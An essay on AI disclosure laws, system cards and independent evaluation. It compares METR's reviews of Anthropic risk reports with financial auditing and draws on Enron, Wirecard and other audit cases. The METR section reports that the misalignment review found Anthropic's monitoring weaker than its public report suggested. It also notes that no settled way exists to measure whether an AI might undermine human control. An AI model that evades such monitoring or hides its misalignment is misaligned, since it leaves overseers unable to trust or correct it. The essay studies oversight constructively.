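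The labels required by the EU and California laws don't show whether a claim is true. A real photograph of an old flood needs no AI label under either law, even with a caption that dates the flood to yesterday.

### Reasons to disclose anyway

Most people want to be told when AI has been used. In the image experiment, 75.7% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real social media, and 13.5% did not. UVA Darden cites a survey in which 94% of news readers wanted to know when journalists used AI. In the same survey, 92% also wanted proof that a human had checked AI material. People don't always use the information they ask for, but such proof would help them more than a label saying that AI was used.

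If the penalty arises because AI use seems unusual, it may also fade as AI becomes ordinary and disclosing its use no longer singles anyone out. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which people distrusted Airbnb host profiles attributed to AI only when they believed that some profiles came from AI and others from humans.

In *I Use AI at Work*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann report that people who often used AI themselves penalised others just as much for disclosing its use. The penalty was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably or believed AI is accurate. The evidence comes from few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the main experiments used American, Dutch and British participants, and that disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising.

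Disclosure can raise trust when readers are already suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written the text when they saw no disclosure. A disclosure settled the question and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew AI had been used, so this benefit may depend on the setting. Perhaps readers of research care more about knowing who did what.

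The strongest reason for disclosure is that it prevents deception, and this holds whether or not trust rises. Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which customers responded similarly to human sales agents and a chatbot, but bought much less once they learned it was a chatbot. The company lost sales, but some of those sales had depended on customers not knowing that they were dealing with a chatbot. Trust that rests on a false belief is not warranted, so losing it is not a harm in itself. Customers may have been wrong to think less of the chatbot's advice, but they were entitled to decide that for themselves.

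The daughter is also entitled to know if the "pharmacist" answering her questions online is a machine, even if its answers are good. Her own pharmacist can go beyond a line at the bottom of a leaflet by telling her which doses he checked against her father's prescription. She can then ask him about the rest.

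## Can outside checks make disclosures worth trusting?

Few people with a pension have read the accounts of the companies it invests in, but they benefit because auditors check those accounts and analysts study them. System cards could work the same way. The daughter would not need to read a hundred pages about her chatbot if pharmacists, academics or professional evaluators did, just as nurses don't need to read a model card if a hospital committee studies it for them.

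Defenders of AI transparency laws can accept most of the evidence that ordinary people skip or misunderstand disclosures, because their case depends on intermediaries, the experts who read the disclosures and on whom everyone else relies. These intermediaries must be competent and independent enough to find what a developer got wrong or left out. The public must also be able to tell good intermediaries from bad ones, or it will be no better able to judge an intermediary's report than the developer's disclosure.

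### How a warning gets lost

Suppose the medicines chatbot does badly on drug combinations. For a warning to reach the daughter, the developer has to find the weakness and report it in the system card. A checker then has to confirm it, somebody has to summarise the findings for the public, and the daughter has to remember the summary when she asks about her father's tablets.

Any of them can fail. The developer's staff may ask too few questions about drug combinations to notice the problem, or may report only an average score. The checker may see only what the company sends her, or may go easy on it because she hopes to be invited back. Even if she writes that the chatbot is "reliable on single drugs and unproven on combinations", a newspaper may shorten this to "Chatbot passes safety check". The daughter then reads the headline and asks about five drugs at once, misled even though nobody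 lied to her.

To learn what a developer left out of a system card, a checker has to test the chatbot herself or see the developer's records.

Approval from some checkers is much stronger evidence that a developer is careful than approval from others. Suppose 80 of 100 developers are careful and 20 are careless. A strict checker approves 72 of the careful developers and 4 of the careless ones, so 95% of those it approves are careful. A lenient checker approves all 80 careful developers and 18 of the careless ones, so only 82% of those it approves are careful, barely more than the 80% the public could have assumed without any check. Careless developers will choose the lenient checker if they are allowed to choose.

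### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the danger of a catastrophe from its models. METR has usually seen more than the public version, so its reviews show what an expert with extra access can add to a disclosure.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research as very low. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised its small sample and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

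Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), were also critical of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they examined the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

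The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating itself. If the risk is low only because a model's capabilities are limited, people should know that its safeguards are weak before a more capable model relies on them. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily have concluded that the safeguards worked.

In November METR criticised another part of the August report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with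 that figure, but "about 2" would have given readers a better idea.

Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3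 or 3 would not have surprised them. Benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a serious concern if faster AI development is dangerous. But the details are also commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell which consideration was decisive.

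In November, a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She declined to give the committee the redacted material and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), six weeks before the assessment appeared. She accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants evaluators to publish enough evidence that outsiders need not also trust their judgement. METR could not do this in November. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team was not unanimous, so even a reader who is certain that METR is honest cannot know whether they would have reached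 METR's conclusion.

### Who pays, and who can say no

Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment, but it did supply free tokens, the units in which companies charge for use of their models. METR has other funders. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR cannot study what happens inside a developer unless the developer lets it in. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers, the evaluators acknowledged that their need for good relations with the companies had affected which redactions they contested. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of the November team, who declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

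Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some METR employees have close friends at those companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. He adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

His essay appeared in September, before METR's two harshest reviews, which an evaluator unwilling to criticize AI companies would probably not have written. But he is right that METR lacks authority. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could report this but could not require Anthropic to go ahead with the check.

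METR's access has since grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, though the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who need the company's permission to enter its offices will always find operational independence hard to achieve.

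### What auditors of accounts can do that METR cannot

When Illinois's yearly independent audits begin in 2028, large developers that would never have invited METR will face outside scrutiny too.

The audits' usefulness will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether each developer has followed its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework could pass every year, while one that had made a precise promise could fail. That would give developers another reason to write vaguely. With an outside standard, vague promises would no longer make the audit easier to pass.

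Accountants already have outside standards, along with several other advantages over METR:

| | Audit of a company listed in the US | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Accounting rules that the company did not write | METR's own methods and judgement |
| Payment | The company pays | Other funders pay; Anthropic supplies tokens |
| Conflicts of interest | Auditors may not own shares in the client or sell it most kinds of consulting | METR discloses its conflicts and decides how to manage them |
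| Missing records | Auditors must qualify their opinion or refuse to give one | METR may tell readers that something is missing |
| Consequences of bad work | Lawsuits, fines, loss of licence | Loss of reputation |
| Supervision | A public body inspects audit firms | No official body |

Unlike accountants, METR does not take fees from the companies it judges, which is an advantage. But it cannot simply copy accountants' standards for measurement. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. An audit standard written today might therefore include only what is easy to count.

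Many of the rules for accountants came from failures. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron's false accounts came to light the next year, and Andersen collapsed in 2002. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required audit firms to change the partner in charge of each audit every five years. It also set up a board to inspect the firms.

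Auditors elsewhere kept missing frauds. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. Bernie Madoff's auditor was a firm with one active accountant, who later pleaded guilty to fraud. Madoff's clients could have learned that he had an auditor without finding out whether the audits were any good.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that auditors' incentives matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to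 report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Illinois could still adopt the whole arrangement, with a state office that collects a fee from developers and assigns the auditors. But random assignment works best with many auditors, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues also expect that California will have to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

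Making audits compulsory also has a drawback. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied private companies in Britain after the government stopped requiring them to have audits. Credit ratings tended to rise for companies that kept their auditors and fall for those that dropped them. Once audits were voluntary, lenders could see which companies were willing to face one. Anthropic may be better regarded for inviting METR in, but it will lose that advantage once every company has to have an auditor. The benefit of examining reluctant companies probably outweighs this loss.

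### Who checks the checkers?

Michael Power, who described how audits can turn into ritual, raises the problem that every checker seems to need a checker. If people distrust a company enough to want an auditor, they may distrust the auditor enough to want an inspector. The United States has inspectors for audit firms, but they have not ended the problem. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used stolen lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine.

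Extra checkers can still make errors much rarer if they fail in different ways. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of serious problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of those problems will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if both rely on the same company records, and the records omit a problem, both will miss it. Hiring another evaluator to read the files METR read would help less than testing the models independently or talking to former employees.

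For example, Financial Times reporters questioned Wirecard's accounts for years while EY approved them, and Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against the reporters. The reporters had different sources from the auditors and gained nothing from Wirecard's approval.

The series of checkers can also stop once the evidence is public, because no single person has to be the final judge. Researchers could overturn the finding about restaurant grades and food poisoning because they could get the hospital records. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can recheck the November assessment in this way.

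### Documents that outsiders can check

Legislators could make the documents themselves easier to check, most usefully by requiring tests that outsiders can repeat. Otherwise, readers have only the company's word for a score in a system card. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. The University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model showed how much an independent repeat can reveal. Developers can train their models on published questions, so a testing body could publish 200 questions about medicines and keep another 200 secret. A chatbot that scores 96% on the first set and 80% on the second has probably learned the published answers.

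Machine-readable fields would solve a smaller problem, which is that each developer now arranges its results differently and researchers who score companies' openness have to hunt for them. Since 2009, American companies have had to label the figures in their financial accounts so that computers can read them. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White found that the gap between buying and selling prices for these companies' shares at first widened around their annual reports, perhaps because small investors feared that experts could make better use of the labelled data. The experts' advantage would do less harm with AI disclosures, since the daughter does not trade against them and could benefit from what they find.

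Companies can also revise a document quietly, so that nobody can hold them to the first version. Dated corrections would prevent this. When METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report, METR published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the review of the original. The nearest evidence of a benefit comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in research may explain part of the difference, but a dated public record makes it harder for researchers to change what they measure after seeing the results.

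SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, which helps readers tell a secret from a gap in the company's knowledge. METR (2025) had seen the full text of an earlier Anthropic report, so it could assess the redactions, and it judged them justified on balance and accurately marked. For the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where to be careful, but it did not lead Anthropic to release anything more. A developer's reason for a redaction is most useful if someone who has read the hidden passage can overrule it.

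Penalties for false statements would not have applied to "not yet by a factor of 2", because it was literally true of Anthropic's central estimate. The Gujarat experiment suggests rewarding checkers for accuracy as well as punishing companies for false statements, but nobody appears to have tried either on AI disclosures and measured the result.

Some facts never get into a document, and outsiders learn them only if an employee speaks up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, and auditors 10%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This does not prove that money made the difference, because health-care fraud may be easier for employees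 to spot. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but does not offer them a reward.

Finally, legislators could test a document on its intended readers before requiring it. In a trial published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch showed people advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Some saw the usual small print, while others saw a short table of how well each drug worked and how often it caused side effects. When asked which drug they would take, 68% of those who saw the table chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print.

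The researchers had developed the table over several years, and it contained results from clinical trials that a regulator had reviewed. A table of a developer's own unverified scores could be just as persuasive even if the scores were wrong. But California could run a trial like the one on the table to test whether a one-page summary of independent chatbot tests leads more people to the better chatbot than a full system card does.
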